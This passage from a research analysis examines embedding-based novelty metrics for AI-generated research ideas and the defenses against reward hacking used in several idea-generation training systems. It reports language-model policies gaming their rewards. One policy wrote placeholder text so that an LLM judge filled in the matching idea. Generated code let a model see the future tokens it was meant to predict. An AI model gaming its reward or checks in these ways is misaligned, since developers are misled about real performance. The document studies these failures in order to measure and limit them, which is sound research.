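Shibayama, Yin and Matsumoto (2021), in *Measuring novelty in science with word embedding*, use a paper's citations instead of comparing its own text with the pool. They count a paper as novel if the works it cites are far apart in meaning. But a generated proposal may cite nothing, or cite unrelated papers that its method doesn't use.

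Diversity measures use distances among a model's own ideas, x₁ to x_n. The mean pairwise distance is

D_pair = 2/(n(n − 1)) · Σ d(x_i, x_j), over all pairs with i < j

The mean distance from the centroid c, which is the average of the n embeddings, is

D_cent = (1/n) · Σ ‖x_i − c‖

When all embeddings have length 1, the average squared distance from the centroid equals D_pair · (n − 1)/n, so the two measures usually agree. Neither measures how many different ideas there are. For example, D_pair is 0.33 for ten ideas that are all 0.33 apart, and also for five copies each of two ideas that are 0.6 apart. In the second case, 25 of the 45 pairs contribute 0.6 and the rest contribute 0.

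### A small example

Suppose the reference pool for the earlier request, which asked for ways to make a language model reason more reliably, has three papers: one on majority voting, one on a trained checker that grades each reasoning step, and one on retrieving worked examples. The similarities below are invented.

| Idea | Voting paper | Checker paper | Retrieval paper | Nearest distance | Mean distance |
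|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, plainly described | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Majority vote as "consensus-calibrated epistemic aggregation" | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.28 | 0.37 |
| Real advance: a step checker that needs no human labels | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.62 | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| Incoherent: "tidal resonance in the grammar of gradients" | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.69 | 0.70 |

Both distances rank the incoherent idea as most novel, because it resembles nothing in the pool. The renamed majority vote is twice as far from its nearest paper as the real advance is. Its vocabulary is new, while the advance builds on a known method and uses the field's ordinary terms.

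Real data give some reason to expect both errors. Aguilar Martín compared 122,331 games, papers and patent applications with earlier ones from before a cutoff date. All of them had a similarity above 0.15 to their nearest predecessor, and even the most isolated scored about 0.4 to 0.6. The median later item was only 0.002 to 0.029 farther from its nearest predecessor than earlier items held out of the pool. Texts from a different collection were 0.08 to 0.32 farther away, so changing the subject raised the distance much more than the passage of time did.

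Distance was also a weak predictor of quality. More isolated games had slightly better reviews (correlation of 0.11 to 0.13), but patent offices granted more isolated applications slightly less often (correlation of about −0.08).

Wording also affects the result. When Aguilar Martín gave GPT-4o an abstract and asked for the paper that should come next, its proposals were on average 0.149 more similar to the abstract than later papers citing the work were. The proposals also reused more of the abstract's phrases, and adjusting for this removed about a third of the gap, or 0.05. This 0.05 reduction is larger than any of the median shifts between earlier and later items. *Research Novelty in Information Systems Journals After ChatGPT* (2026) states that its embedding model cannot fully separate an idea from the language expressing it, and so calls its measure "abstract-level semantic novelty".

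### A benchmark that changes the reference pool

The most thorough test of these measures is the benchmark by Liu and Zhai, which needs no human ratings. They sampled 100 papers from each of ten AI research tasks, such as code generation and drug discovery, and gave each paper a pool of earlier work on its task. They then altered the pool and checked whether the paper's novelty score moved in the right direction. Three axioms define the right direction:

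- Redundancy: the score should fall as the pool covers more of the paper's content.
- Relevance: the score should rise as the pool becomes less relevant to the paper.
- Time: the score should fall as the pool moves later.

Liu and Zhai tested ten systems, eight of them against all three axioms. The table shows pass rates for five. A pass rate is the share of papers whose score moved in the right direction. Ties count as failures, and a score that moved at random would pass about half the time. NovaScore uses a language model to split a paper into claims and check each one against the pool. The AI Scientist judge, part of an automated research system, is a language model that searches the pool before judging a paper. Liu and Zhai ran this judge on only three tasks to save money.

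| Change to the pool | Nearest distance | Relative neighbor density | Local outlier factor (titles) | NovaScore | AI Scientist judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add an exact copy | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Add a paraphrase | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.73 |
| Plant a quarter of the claims across the pool | 0.66 | 0.53 | – | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| Swap in a pool from a distant field | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
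| Remove the papers that the paper cites | 0.59 | 0.79 | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| Use later papers in place of the newest earlier ones | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.40 |

An exact copy reduces the nearest distance to zero, whatever else the pool contains. A paraphrase reduces it to about 0.1, since the paraphrases had an average similarity of 0.90 to the originals. A version of the local outlier factor that used only titles and an embedding model retrained for each pool did no better than chance at finding copies.

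Planted claims are much harder to detect. Liu and Zhai split each paper into about seven claims, reworded them, and added each one to the abstract of a different pool paper. An embedding represents the whole abstract as a single point, and one extra sentence hardly moves it. The nearest distance falls only if an altered abstract was already the closest or becomes the closest. With a quarter of the claims planted, the score did not change for 34% of papers. Even with every claim planted, the average nearest distance fell only from 0.230 to 0.206. Liu and Zhai accept that combining known claims can be a contribution, so they require only that the score fall somewhat.

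Putting all the claims into one paper usually lowered the nearest distance more than spreading them across several papers did, but it lowered relative neighbor density more in only 7% of cases. Relative neighbor density averages over many neighbors, so it changes more when several papers come slightly closer than when one comes much closer.

Both measures almost always gave higher scores when the pool came from a distant field. Removing a paper's own citations from the pool is a smaller change and closer to real use, but it raised the nearest distance for only 59% of papers. For the others, the closest paper was not among those removed. Relative neighbor density did better on this test, but its scores cannot exceed 100. Papers often scored 100 against both a neighboring field and a distant one, so when Liu and Zhai compared the two, the distant field gave the higher score only 59% of the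 time, versus 90% with the nearest distance.

No system reliably scored a paper as less novel against later literature than against earlier literature, even though later authors may have absorbed its ideas. The distance to the nearest paper averaged 0.259 among later papers and 0.252 among the newest earlier ones. The systems did no better than chance even for the 22% of papers whose later pool included work that cited them. This is probably because a field's language drifts, so papers resemble their contemporaries more than older or newer texts. A reference pool that ends years before a model's training data does could therefore make the model's ideas look novel just because they use current terms.

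In conference reviews, Liu and Zhai also found 197 cases where a reviewer challenged a paper's novelty by naming an earlier work. Adding the named work to the pool lowered the nearest distance in 50 cases (25%). In the other 147, another paper was closer, so the distance didn't change. Relative neighbor density fell in 34% of cases. This score averages over more papers, but it is a percentile, so it changes only when the idea's average distance drops below that of another paper. NovaScore fell in 47 cases and rose in 47, as would be expected by chance.

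A language model that reads the related papers and cites its evidence can do better. Liu and Zhai tested one such system, OpenNovelty, on 100 papers from two tasks. It identified the planted source for every exact copy, at least 96% of paraphrases and about 77% of papers whose claims were spread across the pool. It raised no false alarms on 99 unaltered pools. But each paper took about half a million tokens, so OpenNovelty is expensive to run at many points in training.

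These pass rates come from small pools of one or two thousand AI papers. The benchmark scores the same paper against different pools, but a developer measuring how much novelty a defense removes needs to compare different ideas against the same pool. A measure could therefore pass every test and still give a higher score to whichever policy uses stranger language.

### How ideation papers use these distances

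In *Mechanist*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026) use the centroid distance to evaluate a system that proposes hypotheses about how AI models work. They generated 140 hypotheses per domain and embedded them with SPECTER2, a model trained on scientific papers and their citations. Removing the system's graph of earlier research reduced the spread when they compared equal numbers of hypotheses. The centroid distance is reasonable evidence about diversity, although a few off-topic hypotheses would also raise it. It doesn't measure novelty, because the calculation has no reference pool. Wang, Fang and colleagues had a language model rate novelty separately.

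*MindFlow* (2026) defines novelty as 1 minus an idea's average similarity to a reference corpus, and scores the motivation and the method separately. Averaging over a large corpus hides copies. If an idea copies one paper exactly and has an average similarity of 0.40 to the other 999, its average similarity to all 1,000 is only 0.4006. The formula therefore works only with a small corpus of closely related papers.

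Averaging over only the closest matches reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. In *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery* by Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues (2026), a search system chooses the hypothesis with the lowest average similarity to the 25 most similar ones it has already tested. They point out that a near-duplicate or even the negation of an earlier hypothesis can be chosen if that earlier hypothesis was itself far from the rest. They added a language-model step that removes duplicates, and dropping this step hurt the search more than dropping the distance rule did. The system compares hypotheses only with those it has already tested, so it can choose one that someone published decades ago.

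*Hallucination as a Feature, not a Defect* (Rodríguez Álvarez, 2026) measures an idea's novelty as its distance from ideas that simpler prompting methods produced for the same problem. An idea counts as highly novel if its distance would put it in the top quarter of ideas from direct prompting. A quarter of the directly prompted ideas therefore qualify by definition, even if they are ordinary. If a developer measured distance from an undefended policy's ideas in the same way, the score would show how much the defense had changed the ideas, but not whether they were new to science.

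The study also uses simple word counts as its vectors and treats an idea as a duplicate only if its similarity to another is at least 0.90. Reworded copies can easily score below that threshold. Even with a trained embedding model, Liu and Zhai's paraphrases had an average similarity of 0.90, so the same threshold would probably miss many of them.

*LigBench* turns similarity into a novelty score from 0 to 5. Wang and colleagues retrieve related papers and combine the highest similarity with the average:

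s = 0.6 · (highest similarity) + 0.4 · (mean similarity)

similarity-based novelty = 5 / (1 + exp(12 · (s − 0.72)))

In the small example, the renamed majority vote scores 3.0, the real advance 1.2 and the incoherent idea 5.0. Because this part makes up 70% of the final score, the advance would get 2.4 and the incoherent idea 3.5 even with full marks for the advance and zero for the incoherent idea in the language model's estimate. LigBench first rewrites every idea under four standard headings, which may remove some jargon, but an idea that remains unlike the literature still gets a high score.

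The midpoint of 0.72 is close to the median similarity of 0.71 in LigBench's collection of machine learning papers, so a middling score means roughly that an idea is as similar to related work as is usual in that collection. This holds only with the same embedding model and a similar way of retrieving papers. The curve is steep near the midpoint, where a change of 0.05 in s moves the final score by about half a point, more than the 0.39-point gap between accepted and rejected papers. Wang and colleagues chose the weights that best matched human novelty judgments, with a correlation of 0.72, but they don't say who made the judgments or how many there were.

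### Which part of a novelty cost can distances detect?

A rise in near-copies is the easiest loss of novelty to detect. If 5% of an undefended policy's ideas lie very close to a published paper, compared with 15% of a defended policy's, the defense has probably made the model repeat more existing work. The cutoff for "very close" should be based on distances between known paraphrases under the same embedding model. Someone should also read the flagged ideas, because a real advance described in ordinary language can lie close to its predecessor.

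The developer can also detect a shrinking spread by drawing the same number of ideas per request from each policy and comparing the mean pairwise distance within each set. A clear fall suggests that the ideas have become more alike. It could also mean that the defense has removed nonsense or imposed a standard template, so it helps to discard incoherent ideas and have a language model rewrite the rest in one style before embedding them.

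An average distance from the literature is a much less trustworthy measure of lost novelty. Suppose an undefended policy produces 20 incoherent ideas, 40 renamed majority votes and 40 real advances like those in the small example, while a defended one produces 20 renamed majority votes and 80 real advances. The average nearest distance falls from 0.31 to 0.17 even though the number of real advances doubles. Discarding the incoherent ideas lowers the undefended policy's average to 0.21, but the defended policy still appears less novel because it renames fewer old methods.

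Distances also can't show whether a defense has replaced new ideas with combinations of known claims, since planting a paper's claims across the pool barely changed the paper's score. To check for this, a developer can use distance to choose which papers to read and leave the judgment to an expert or a language model. In the disputes Liu and Zhai collected, the work the reviewer named had a median rank of eighth among the paper's nearest neighbors, so a shortlist of the 20 nearest papers would have included it more than half the time.

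## What have idea-generating systems reported when they added defenses?

At least six teams have trained language models to propose research ideas while trying to limit reward hacking. None of the results below comes from training the same model with a defense at several strengths and measuring novelty each time. Some teams rated novelty before and after training, so their results don't separate the defense's effect from that of training itself. Others compared results with and without a defense but measured only which ideas a judge preferred.

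### Rewarding a match with a published paper

In *Debate as Reward*, Salimi and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model against a judge that compared each idea with the abstract of a real paper on the same question. One question was how to estimate mutual information, a measure of how much one variable reveals about another, more flexibly and accurately. The real paper used normalizing flows, which are neural networks that reshape a simple probability distribution into a complicated one. The judge gave a reward of 1 to an idea that also used normalizing flows, although it left out the paper's theory and applications, and would have given 0 to a different solution.

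The policy earned the reward without a matching idea by writing ideas that were extremely long, vague, or full of specific but irrelevant detail. In the strangest case, it wrote "... your answer here ..." instead of an idea. The judge was a language model with the question and the abstract in its prompt, so it filled in the missing idea itself, matched it to the abstract, and awarded the point.

Average reward stayed near zero for about six epochs (passes through the training data), then rose sharply and settled near 1.0 by epoch 11. Anyone watching only the reward would have thought training had succeeded. Salimi and colleagues found the hack by reading rewarded outputs and fixed it by changing the judge.

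They used no KL penalty, but an ordinary one probably would not have stopped this hack. Under the earlier log(1/q) formula, a penalty with β = 0.05 outweighs a reward of 1 only if the reference model writes placeholders in fewer than about two of every billion outputs. The model learned to write placeholders within a few epochs of training, so the reference model probably wrote them much more often than that.

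### How strict should the judge be?

The main defense was the panel described earlier, with two "Analysts" and an "Evaluator". Each Analyst breaks the idea and the abstract down into methods and compares the two sets, and then the Evaluator decides. Salimi and colleagues chose this panel after trying more than 50 prompts and several designs on the 177 expert-labeled ideas from their training runs, which included known hacks. An early version also had a "Moderator", which kept the discussion on methods, and a "Critic", which looked for gaps in the Analyst's reasoning.

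| Judge design | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding similarity | 0.58 | 0.69 |
| Checklist of the method's parts | 0.80 | 0.47 |
| One model, asked once | 0.85 | 0.49 |
| Simulated peer review of novelty | 0.90 | 0.42 |
| Early version without the Critic | 0.897 | 0.322 |
| Early version without the Moderator | 0.977 | 0.205 |
| Early version without the Evaluator | 1.00 | 0.033 |
| Three Analysts and an Evaluator | 0.962 | 0.372 |
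| Two Analysts and an Evaluator (chosen) | 1.00 | 0.300 |

Salimi and colleagues prioritized precision (the share of rewarded ideas that truly match) over recall (the share of true matches that are rewarded) because rewarding a false match trains the policy to exploit the reward, while missing a true match only wastes a good example.

The published accuracy figures imply that about 56 of the 177 ideas were true matches and that the chosen panel rewarded only about 17 of them per run, so its perfect precision is based on few ideas. With 17 correct rewards out of 17, the true error rate could still be as high as 16%, and repeating the test five times on the same ideas does not narrow this much. Without the Evaluator, the judge rewarded about two ideas per run. The test also includes only hacks that earlier policies had found, whereas a policy in training keeps finding new ones.

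Low recall in the judge slows training, because the policy learns nothing from a question when all its ideas earn zero. Suppose one in ten of the policy's ideas matches the paper. With eight ideas per question, a perfect judge would reward at least one idea on 57% of questions, while a judge that misses 70% of matches would do so on only 22%.

Low recall reduces novelty only if the judge misses unusual matches more often than ordinary ones. Salimi and colleagues already have the data for a first check. They could ask experts to rate the novelty of the matches the panel accepted (about 17) and those it rejected (about 39), and see whether the rejected ones are more unusual.

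### Why did rated novelty rise?

Experts rated a model's ideas as more novel after it was trained with a reward for matching published papers, even though such a reward might seem to discourage originality. Across ideas for 30 open research questions, average novelty rose from 2.83 to 3.43 on a five-point scale. Effectiveness also rose, from 2.93 to 3.38, while feasibility fell slightly, from 3.29 to 3.13.

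The choice of papers may explain the rise. Salimi and colleagues trained the policy to match highly rated conference papers that appeared after the original model's knowledge cutoff, so it had to move away from the stock ideas it already tended to produce. The 30 test questions came from doctoral candidates' current or planned research, so there was no target paper to match. The result still depends on the reference pool. An idea that earns the full reward in training counts as new against the literature before the cutoff, but as a near copy if the pool includes the target paper.

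Selection also contributed to the experts' result. For each question, the trained model wrote ten ideas and then picked the one it considered most novel, while the original model wrote just one. The experts did not rate the trained model's ideas without this selection, but a language-model judge did:

| Questions from | Original model | After training | After training, best of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
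| ICLR 2024 papers | 3.77 | 4.14 | 4.28 |
| NeurIPS 2025 papers | 3.42 | 4.06 | 4.11 |

By this judge's scores, training accounts for most of the gain. But the judge was another Qwen model, and language models' novelty ratings often differ from experts'.

The training algorithm may also determine whether novelty rises or falls. Salimi and colleagues trained another policy with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older method than GRPO. On the ICLR questions, its novelty score was 3.56, below the original model's 3.77. But when the judge compared ideas in pairs, the PPO policy came out slightly ahead of the original model, so the direction of the change can also depend on how the judge scores novelty.

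A higher average doesn't guarantee unusual ideas either. One expert asked how to detect a model's false statements without access to the truth. The trained model proposed asking follow-up questions and looking for contradictions among the answers. AI Scientist-v2, an automated research system in the same comparison, proposed much the same idea, which was to check whether a model answers related prompts consistently.

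These results do not isolate the strict panel's effect on novelty, because Salimi and colleagues compared their judge designs on a fixed set of ideas and did not report novelty for policies trained under each design. To measure how much the panel reduces novelty, they could train a second policy with the single-model judge and compare the two policies' novelty at the same gold reward.

### Penalties for poor quality

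Before TIGER's reward model scores an idea, a separate language model rewrites it in plain language, removing promotional wording and unsupported certainty while keeping the scientific content. This should stop the policy from raising its reward with confident prose. A quality judge then reads the original version and sets the five penalties described earlier.

For the novelty penalty, Gu and colleagues told the judge that renaming a method, paraphrasing it or applying it under a different label does not count as a contribution. "Consensus-calibrated epistemic aggregation", the renamed majority vote in the earlier example, should therefore lose points if the literature review mentions majority voting. The judge measures novelty only against that review, so an idea copied from a paper that the review omits could escape the penalty.

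GRPO uses only relative rewards, so the penalty also has no effect when all eight ideas for a request are equally derivative. It can make the policy favor the most original of the eight, but it cannot push the policy toward kinds of ideas it never samples.

Gu and colleagues tested these components by training versions of one policy that each lacked one component. They compared each version with full TIGER on 76 new requests, using GPT-5.6 Terra as the judge. The same language model had supplied the ratings used to train this policy's reward model.

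| Component removed | Full TIGER preferred | Reduced version preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Quality judge, with all five penalties | 69 | 7 |
| Reward model | 51 | 25 |
| Neutral rewriting | 45 | 31 |

The first two differences are too large to plausibly be due to chance. The third is much less certain, since a fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven about 14% of the time.

The 69-to-7 result is strong evidence that the quality judge helped produce ideas that Terra preferred. It is weak evidence about novelty, because Terra was asked only which idea it preferred. A judge can prefer a less novel idea because it is clearer, is easier to test or describes earlier work more accurately. Without the quality judge, training did not directly discourage invented results or incoherent plans, and Terra might have rejected such proposals however original they were.

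Terra's earlier ratings show how easily this could happen. To train the reward model, Terra gave each idea seven scores from 0 to 100. Two were for novelty, one with the literature at hand and one without. The others were for significance, plausibility, feasibility, expected effectiveness and excitement. Suppose the quality penalties lower both novelty scores by 20 points and raise the other five by 10 points each. The total rises by 10 points, so if Terra chooses the idea with the higher total, it chooses the less novel one. Full TIGER could have won all 69 comparisons this way.

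An example from another TIGER policy, trained on ratings from Claude Haiku 4.5, shows the difficulty. The request was for ideas on creating simulated environments in which language models learn to use tools. Before training, the model proposed a framework for generating environments with changing conditions and several interacting agents. After training, it proposed an experiment testing whether agents learn better in environments with programmed rules than in ones where a language model tracks the state. The reward model's score rose from 3.27 to 4.64. The second proposal is much more specific and easier to test. But it compares existing kinds of environment, while the first describes a new system, though vaguely, so experts could reasonably disagree about which is more novel.

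The experiment also removed all five penalties at once, so it can't separate their effects. The novelty penalty may have increased novelty while the feasibility penalty reduced it. Gu and colleagues gave every penalty the same weight and set the KL penalty to zero, so the experiment compares only two settings, on and off. If Terra gave its seven separate scores to both ideas in each of the 76 existing pairs, comparing the novelty scores would give at least a rough estimate of how much novelty the quality judge added or removed.

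### Can measured results prevent narrowing?

A team could avoid flawed judges by carrying out each idea and measuring how well it works. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this. One language model proposes a change to a training program, another turns the proposal into code, and a cluster of GPUs runs the code, with the result used as the reward.

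One task was to improve the training of a 1.5-billion-parameter model for math problems. The reward was accuracy on a validation set. The other was to improve the training of a 124-million-parameter language model within 25 minutes. Its reward was 1 divided by the validation loss, which is lower when the model predicts better. In both tasks, an idea whose code failed to run earned 0.

Measured results still needed protection from hacking. During early development, some ideas changed the small language model so that it could see the future words it was supposed to predict. In response, Si and colleagues made the model predict one token at a time in the final test. They also kept the evaluation settings fixed and, on the math task, prevented the coding model from changing the validation code. These defenses protect the measurement without keeping the policy near familiar ideas, so there is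 no obvious reason for them to reduce novelty.

Si and colleagues then trained Qwen3-30B with GRPO. The average reward of its ideas rose from 0.253 to 0.343 over 40 rounds on the math task and from 0.194 to 0.246 over 68 rounds on the language-modeling task. The highest reward in each round fluctuated with no clear upward trend on either task. The highest reward matters more for research, because one breakthrough is worth more than many safe improvements.

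At the same time, the ideas became much less diverse. On the language-modeling task, the policy increasingly proposed two simple tricks. One replaced a standard normalization layer with a slightly different one, and the other averaged the model's weights over recent checkpoints. The number of ideas using one of these tricks rose from 51 of 128 at the start to 119 by the end.

The zero reward for failed code probably explains much of this. In a separate experiment, the best idea found for the math task reached 69.4% accuracy, compared with 48.0% for the original program. If the code for an idea this good ran only 40% of the time, its average reward would be 0.28. A trivial change that left accuracy at 48.0% and ran 95% of the time would average 0.46, so training would favor the trivial change. In the actual runs, ideas that followed longer reasoning failed more often, and the policy's reasoning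 became shorter during training.

Fewer failures might account for the whole rise in average reward on the language-modeling task. The original program's loss of 3.255 corresponds to a reward of 0.307. If every idea that ran had matched that reward, the average would have risen from 0.194 to 0.246 as the share of ideas that ran rose from 63% to 80%.

So narrowing can occur even when the reward is a measured result. But the reward is still a proxy for the quality of the idea, because it also depends on what the coding model can implement. Si and colleagues note that some promising ideas failed because the model could not implement them. A better coding model might therefore be a defense that increases diversity.

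The 69.4% result came from evolutionary search, which leaves the model's weights unchanged. In each round, the model receives earlier ideas with their results, then proposes variations on the successful ones as well as new ideas. Within ten rounds, search also cut the time needed to train the small language model to a target loss from 35.9 to 19.7 minutes. Search keeps its best results, so it doesn't need to improve the average idea. However, it used stronger models than reinforcement learning did, such as Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so differences between their results may not come from the method alone.

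Si and colleagues tried three ways to counter the narrowing during reinforcement learning, all on the math task:

- They added examples of earlier ideas and their results to the prompt, which brought no significant improvement in the early rounds.
- They rewarded longer outputs. The reasoning stopped getting shorter, but the total reward did not rise.
- They subtracted a penalty for similarity to the previous round's ideas. Similarity stayed steady and the reward for effectiveness generally rose, but not markedly more than without the penalty.

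The similarity penalty comes closest to a test of how protecting diversity affects quality. The early results are mildly encouraging, since the penalty appeared to maintain diversity without an obvious loss of effectiveness. But Si and colleagues stopped the run early and tried only one version of the penalty. They had measured the collapse onto two dominant tricks on the other task, so it is unclear whether the penalty would have prevented it.

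The penalty used Jaccard similarity, which is the number of distinct tokens two texts share divided by the number that appear in either. A policy can lower this score by rewording an idea. "Average the saved model weights" and "apply exponential moving average to checkpoints" describe nearly the same trick but share only one of ten distinct words, so their similarity is 0.1. Steady similarity could therefore mean that the policy kept exploring or that it only reworded its ideas.

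Si and colleagues did not assess novelty, but they noticed that several ideas from the search closely resembled papers from the previous three months, which the models had not looked up. A model could have produced such an idea independently, and it could still count as a near-copy when compared with an up-to-date reference pool.

### Rewards based on citations

In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong and colleagues include a KL penalty in the training objective. The appendix lists the penalty's strength as 0.001 for the idea generator and 0.03 for the judge. They do not report trying other values for the generator.

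A penalty of 0.001 is extremely weak for this reward. Each idea competes against seven others, so one more win raises its reward by 1/7, or about 0.14. By the earlier formula, this gap multiplies an idea's relative odds by e^((1/7)/0.001), or roughly 10⁶². The formula is a rough guide because it assumes fixed rewards, but an idea's share of wins depends on its competitors. Even so, the penalty could do little to protect a rare idea that the judge slightly underrates or to limit a hack that the judge slightly overrates.

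The tournament also hides overoptimization. Every comparison has one winner and one loser, so the average reward in each group is always 0.5, whether all eight ideas are excellent or all eight are reward hacks. The developers therefore need an outside judge to see any change in the ideas' overall quality.

Tong and colleagues compared two reward models of different quality, an untrained judge and a trained one. The untrained judge picked the more cited of two real papers 58.1% of the time and the trained judge 77.3%, counting only choices that stayed the same when the order of the papers was swapped. They used each judge to train a 30-billion-parameter policy, then had three other language models compare the policy's ideas with those of the original model. The policy won 73.0% of comparisons when the untrained judge supplied the reward and 81.5% when the trained judge did.

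A more accurate reward model is a defense against hacking, so this comparison does test two strengths of defense. But the evaluators predicted which idea would earn more citations, the same task the reward model was trained on, rather than judging which was more novel. Citations can favor popular subjects. In one published example, the judge correctly picked a paper on an optimization algorithm over one on generating training data, partly because it predicted that interest in optimization would last longer. An idea generator could learn to choose such subjects without becoming more original. Tong and colleagues leave better recognition of distinctive and diverse ideas to future work.

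In *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact*, Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) tried to reduce the influence of popular subjects. Their reward model takes a research goal and an idea and predicts which of five levels of yearly citations the idea would reach. Because the policy's competing ideas all address the same goal, the goal's popularity gives none of them an advantage, but an idea can still score higher by including a fashionable technique.

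To limit hacking, Kale and colleagues used one set of 50,000 papers for the reward model and a different set for the policy. This should keep the policy from being rewarded for reproducing papers whose citation levels the reward model has memorized. But it can't correct a general bias, because a reward model that overrates fashionable terms will do so with any set of papers. They also used a KL penalty of 0.01, which is again weak because neighboring citation levels differ by 1.25 in reward.

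The reward model predicted the exact level 48.0% of the time, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5. After training, a panel of judges rated 51.66% of the policy's ideas as impactful, up from 30.66% for the original model. Like the evaluation by Tong and colleagues, this measures expected impact. An idea can have a large impact by slightly extending a popular method, so novelty could have risen or fallen.

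### Rewarding improvement from draft to draft

In *DeepInnovator*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model to revise its ideas over several drafts. A comment model suggests improvements, and a separate reward model, which is given the original paper's idea, scores each new draft and the previous one. The reward is the increase in score from one draft to the next. Because the comment model does not score drafts, the trained model cannot raise its reward just by repeating phrases from the comments, but it can still exploit flaws in the reward model.

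Under this formula, a policy could also hack the reward by writing a poor first draft. If the reward model always gives the same draft the same score, the increases add up to the final score minus the first score. Drafts that score 3, 5 and 7 earn a total of 4, while drafts that score 6, 7 and 8 earn only 2, even though the final draft is better. Fan and colleagues found that later drafts tended to beat the first, which would happen with either real improvement or a deliberately weak start. But the finished ideas also beat those of the original model, so weak first drafts cannot be the whole explanation.

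Length affected the reward model's scores in DeepInnovator, so Fan and colleagues penalized ideas shorter than 3,000 characters or longer than 5,000. TIGER penalizes anything over 2,000, so every proposal would be penalized by at least one of the two systems. DeepInnovator leaves more room for an unusual idea that needs a long explanation, but an idea that takes only a paragraph to describe must be padded to avoid the penalty.

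This team measured novelty separately. A panel of language models found the trained model's idea more novel than the original model's in 80.53% of comparisons. Experts in law, education and biotechnology, fields absent from the training data, also favored the trained model on novelty, in 32 of 40 decided comparisons. Against GPT-4o, the trained model won 24 of 41, too close to even to establish a difference.

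These results are good evidence that the training process as a whole produced ideas that experts found more novel. But the main experiments include no policy trained without the defenses, so we can't tell how much the defenses raised or lowered novelty, if at all.

### The six systems compared

The table shows what each team tested.

| Team | Main defenses | Did the team vary their strength? | Did the team measure novelty or diversity? |
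|---|---|---|---|
| Salimi and colleagues | A stricter panel of judges | Yes, but only when testing judges on a fixed set of ideas | Novelty, before and after training |
| Gu and colleagues | Neutral rewriting; penalties for quality, format and length | On or off only | Not separately; the tests asked for overall preference |
| Si and colleagues | Protected evaluation; a similarity penalty | Similarity penalty on or off only | Diversity, by counting two common tricks and by word overlap |
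| Tong and colleagues | A trained judge; a KL penalty of 0.001 | Two judges, one KL setting | No; the tests asked about predicted citations |
| Fan and colleagues | Separate comment and reward models; length limits; a KL penalty | Not in the main experiments | Novelty, against the original model and others |
| Kale and colleagues | Separate data for the reward model and policy; a KL penalty of 0.01 | Not in the main experiments | The main results measure expected impact |

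## Has anyone plotted hacking reduction against lost novelty?

No one appears to have plotted how much novelty a policy's research ideas lose as a stronger defense makes hacking rarer. Several published experiments come close, but most either measure something other than hacking or vary something other than a defense. The closest is in drug design, where chemists have tracked false discoveries and similarity to known molecules in the same training runs.

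### What the plot would contain

On such a plot, each point would represent one policy trained with a defense at one strength, with its hacking rate on the horizontal axis and the average novelty of its ideas on the vertical axis. An undefended policy would be the baseline. Each point should also be labeled with its policy's gold reward, unless all the policies have the same gold reward.

The numbers in the earlier three-idea example are enough to plot hacking reduction against lost novelty. The conventional idea and the hack each have a novelty of 1, and the good unusual idea has a novelty of 5.

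| Policy | Hacking rate | Average novelty | Mean gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty, β = 0.5 | 77% | 1.34 | 0.40 |
| KL penalty, β = 1 | 41% | 1.18 | 0.68 |
| KL penalty, β = 2 | 21% | 1.09 | 0.84 |
| Repaired reward model, β = 0.5 | 6% | 2.42 | 1.65 |

The first three points lie on a straight line because the penalty shrinks the hack and the unusual idea in the same proportion. Every ten-point cut in the hacking rate lowers average novelty by about 0.04. The repaired reward model lies far above that line, with less hacking and more novelty. A plot of real data could separate blunt defenses from precise ones in the same way.

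A search of arXiv preprints from June 2025 onward found no plot of hacking reduction against lost novelty for research ideas. The search did not cover older papers, journals or company reports, and it could have missed a plot that uses different terms, so an obscure example may exist.

Some experiments measure one axis of this plot but not the other. Li and colleagues varied the KL penalty and measured hacking, but their multiplication problems have one right answer each, so novelty has no meaning there. Si and colleagues tracked the similarity and effectiveness of research ideas under a similarity penalty, but did not report a hacking rate. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) covers creative writing and clinical counseling. In its method, a language model looks for new hacks during training and writes penalties against them. The paper treats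 a rising reward with a falling benchmark score as the sign of hacking. That would work as a horizontal axis for open-ended writing, but the benchmarks measure quality rather than novelty, and the penalty weight stays at 0.5 instead of varying.

Evidence from image generation suggests that reducing hacking may not always reduce novelty. In *GARDO* (2025), a generator trained without a KL penalty earned a high proxy reward but did badly on other quality measures and on diversity. An ordinary KL penalty reduced the hacking, but proxy reward was more than ten points lower after the same amount of computation. Hacking and low diversity occurred together here, so a defense could have reduced hacking and increased diversity.

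### Feasibility, coherence and accuracy are not hacking rates

Researchers who study idea generators have often compared novelty with another quality, usually feasibility, coherence or predictive accuracy. These comparisons resemble the missing plot, but none of the three can replace the hacking rate. Feasible, coherent and accurate ideas can be hacks too:

| Proposal | Feasible? | Coherent? | Prediction correct? | Reward hack? |
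|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority voting under a new name, with a high score for its long experiment plan | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A plan that cites invented results, with a high score for its confidence | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| A sound study that needs 20 years of patient records | No | Yes | Unknown | No |
| A well-argued hypothesis that turns out to be false | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Unlike feasibility, coherence and accuracy, the hacking rate also depends on the reward model. If a developer repairs the reward model so that renamed methods score poorly, the first proposal no longer succeeds as a hack, but its other three qualities don't change. Those three are better thought of as aspects of quality, so they could help to label the points.

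### A novelty requirement for automated researchers

Chen and colleagues tested the effect of restricting a research system to surprising ideas. Each of their automated researchers is an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 that tries to fix one safety failure in a small language model. The agent proposes a training method and trains the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU. It then receives a score, based on three to five benchmarks, for how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result the method closes. The agent uses what it has learned to propose another method.

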